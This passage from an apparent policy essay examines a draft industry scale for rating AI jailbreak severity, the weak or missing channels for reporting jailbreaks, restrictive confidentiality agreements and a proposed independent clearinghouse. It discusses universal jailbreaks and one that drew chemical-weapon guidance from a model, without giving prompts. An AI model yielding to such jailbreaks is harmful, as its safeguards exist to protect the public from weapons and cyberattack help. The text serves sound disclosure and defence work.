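The Forum combines the first two scores into a measure of severity and the other two into a measure of likelihood. This separates how bad an attack would be from how soon it might happen. With a single total, a very dangerous technique that only one laboratory knows about might score about the same as a mildly harmful one that is widely available online, even though the two need different responses. Capability gain, the factor with the most weight, sets both a minimum and a maximum for the others.

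As Tom's Hardware describes it, though, the capability score uses different reference points at each end of the scale. A zero means no improvement on existing tools, while a three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. If an older model is worse at hacking than free tools, a jailbreak that removed all its safeguards would seem to qualify for both a zero and a three. The Forum could fix this by comparing with existing tools at both ends.

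The Forum invited comments until December 21, 2026, and advised against relying on the draft in the meantime. Kumari, in *Explained*, adds that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. A useful trial would have several companies and outside experts rate the same jailbreaks without seeing one another's scores. If one team rates a jailbreak "low" and another rates it "critical", using the same set of labels will hide their disagreement without resolving it.

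### When every available model is weak

Both drafts compare what a jailbreak provides with what attackers can already get, including from other AI models. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to help knock a website offline. This gives an attacker little advantage, because black-market services sell such attacks and language models with fewer safeguards will also help.

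Suppose three companies' models can all write effective ransomware once jailbroken, and no other tool can. The first company receives a jailbreak report and rates it zero for capability gain, because an attacker could jailbreak either of the other two models instead. The other companies reason the same way about their own models. Each rating is correct, because fixing one model alone would barely inconvenience an attacker. But the ratings give no company a reason to fix its model, even though attackers would lose this help entirely if all three did.

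The problem could already arise, because FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak on a better-protected model may therefore get a low severity rating for any task those two models can do. The companies with the weakest safeguards would then lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks on other companies' models.

A better baseline would count only what attackers can get without jailbreaking anything. It would still include scanners, search engines and downloadable models, since no developer can withdraw them, but would count a competitor's hosted model only for what it does in ordinary use. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 largely meets this stricter standard, because Anthropic says the other models found the flaws without being jailbroken.

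The present baseline is reasonable for a security team with ten reports and time to fix three, which should start with those where its own work will make a difference. But the relative rating is a bad guide for governments and industry bodies, which can ask all the companies to act together. They need a separate rating of how much harm the unlocked behaviour could do, regardless of who else offers it. The Forum goes a little way towards this by stressing that a zero rating doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies.

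### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Amazon could take its finding straight to the White House, but most people who find a jailbreak have trouble reaching even the company that made the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this problem from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. FAR.AI therefore has an interest in how the reporting system develops, but many of their complaints concern published rules that anyone can check.

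#### Missing channels

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers had to apply to join. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme.

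Users of Google's products could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content. Neither option gave them a place to describe how they had got the answer, and Google didn't promise to act on the form. SpaceXAI directed people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

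Researchers also take a legal risk, because looking for harmful output usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Companies promise legal protection to people who report ordinary security flaws, but those promises may not cover jailbreaks. Someone who finds a serious one may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

Anthropic's new channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks on Fable 5 is much better than its closed programme for weapons jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But the channel doesn't pay, and it covers only one model and one kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference between the two, since Anthropic opened the new channel after the government forced Fable 5 offline.

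#### Confidentiality agreements

People who join the bounty programmes give up most of their freedom to discuss what they find. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak without consent, even after it is fixed. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. It isn't clear whether a researcher may warn a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same technique.

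Overly strict confidentiality agreements keep some skilled people away from bounty programs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite largely critical reactions on the forum Hacker News to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, including one from a user who was interested in the work but reluctant to sign. Such agreements can also lead people to post their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can copy them before the developer has a patch.

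#### Developers grading their own flaws

Once a report arrives, the developer decides how serious the finding is, often by criteria that the researcher never sees. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood testing has an obvious reason to underrate the finding, and a higher rating may also require it to pay a larger bounty. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

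The Fable 5 dispute shows why outside grading would help developers too. Anthropic may well have been right that Amazon's finding was minor, but it was the least credible judge of that. An independent rating in the first 24 hours might have reassured officials, or shown Anthropic that it had missed something.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons for keeping some of this confidential. If a working jailbreak becomes public before the developer patches it, attackers can use it without having to find it themselves. The same technique may also work on other companies' models long after the first company has fixed its own.

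Instructions for a chemical weapon are just as useful after the developer has patched the jailbreak that produced them, whereas a software exploit is of little use against people who have updated their software. This makes a permanent ban on publishing such instructions easy to justify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep both harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but they object to agreements that also forbid researchers to say, after the fix, that a jailbreak existed and roughly how it worked.

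Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, which is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic finished its patch for Amazon's technique in under three weeks, which supports their view for narrow jailbreaks. Google's argument is stronger for universal jailbreaks, since UK AISI kept finding new ones in GPT-5.6 after each of OpenAI's fixes. But if a fix will be slow, the developer has more reason to learn of the weakness early, so slow fixes don't justify having no channel for reporting jailbreaks.

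Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to leave jailbreak reports unanswered, so as not to create a record of what they knew. They have no direct evidence that this explains any particular case, and outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a company having too few staff to reply.

### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes immediately. Confidentiality agreements should let researchers notify governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. Developers should publish their grading criteria and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. Bounties should run all year and cover more kinds of harm. Companies should also share jailbreak data more regularly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement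 for sharing it.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, after an identity check. The clearinghouse would grade it on a common scale, with help from specialists who could judge whether the output was dangerous. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep the details confidential for a limited period while the developers worked on fixes. Afterwards, the researcher could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

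The model for responding to a jailbreak is the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs between companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore it.

A clearinghouse would fix the duplicated reporting and much of the self-grading, but its collection of unpatched jailbreaks for every major model would be an extremely attractive target for thieves. It would need security as good as the developers' own. If the developers funded the clearinghouse, they might also press for lenient grades.

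The hardest rule to write would be how long a finding stays confidential. Suppose a technique works on four models, and three developers fix it within a month while the fourth does nothing. Publishing the technique would endanger the fourth developer's users and anyone attackers could use its model to harm, but waiting for a fix would let that developer keep the finding secret indefinitely, which the proposal is meant to prevent. The clearinghouse could set a fixed deadline, after which it would name the unpatched model and disclose how severe the problem is, but withhold the method. Customers and governments could then press the developer to fix it.
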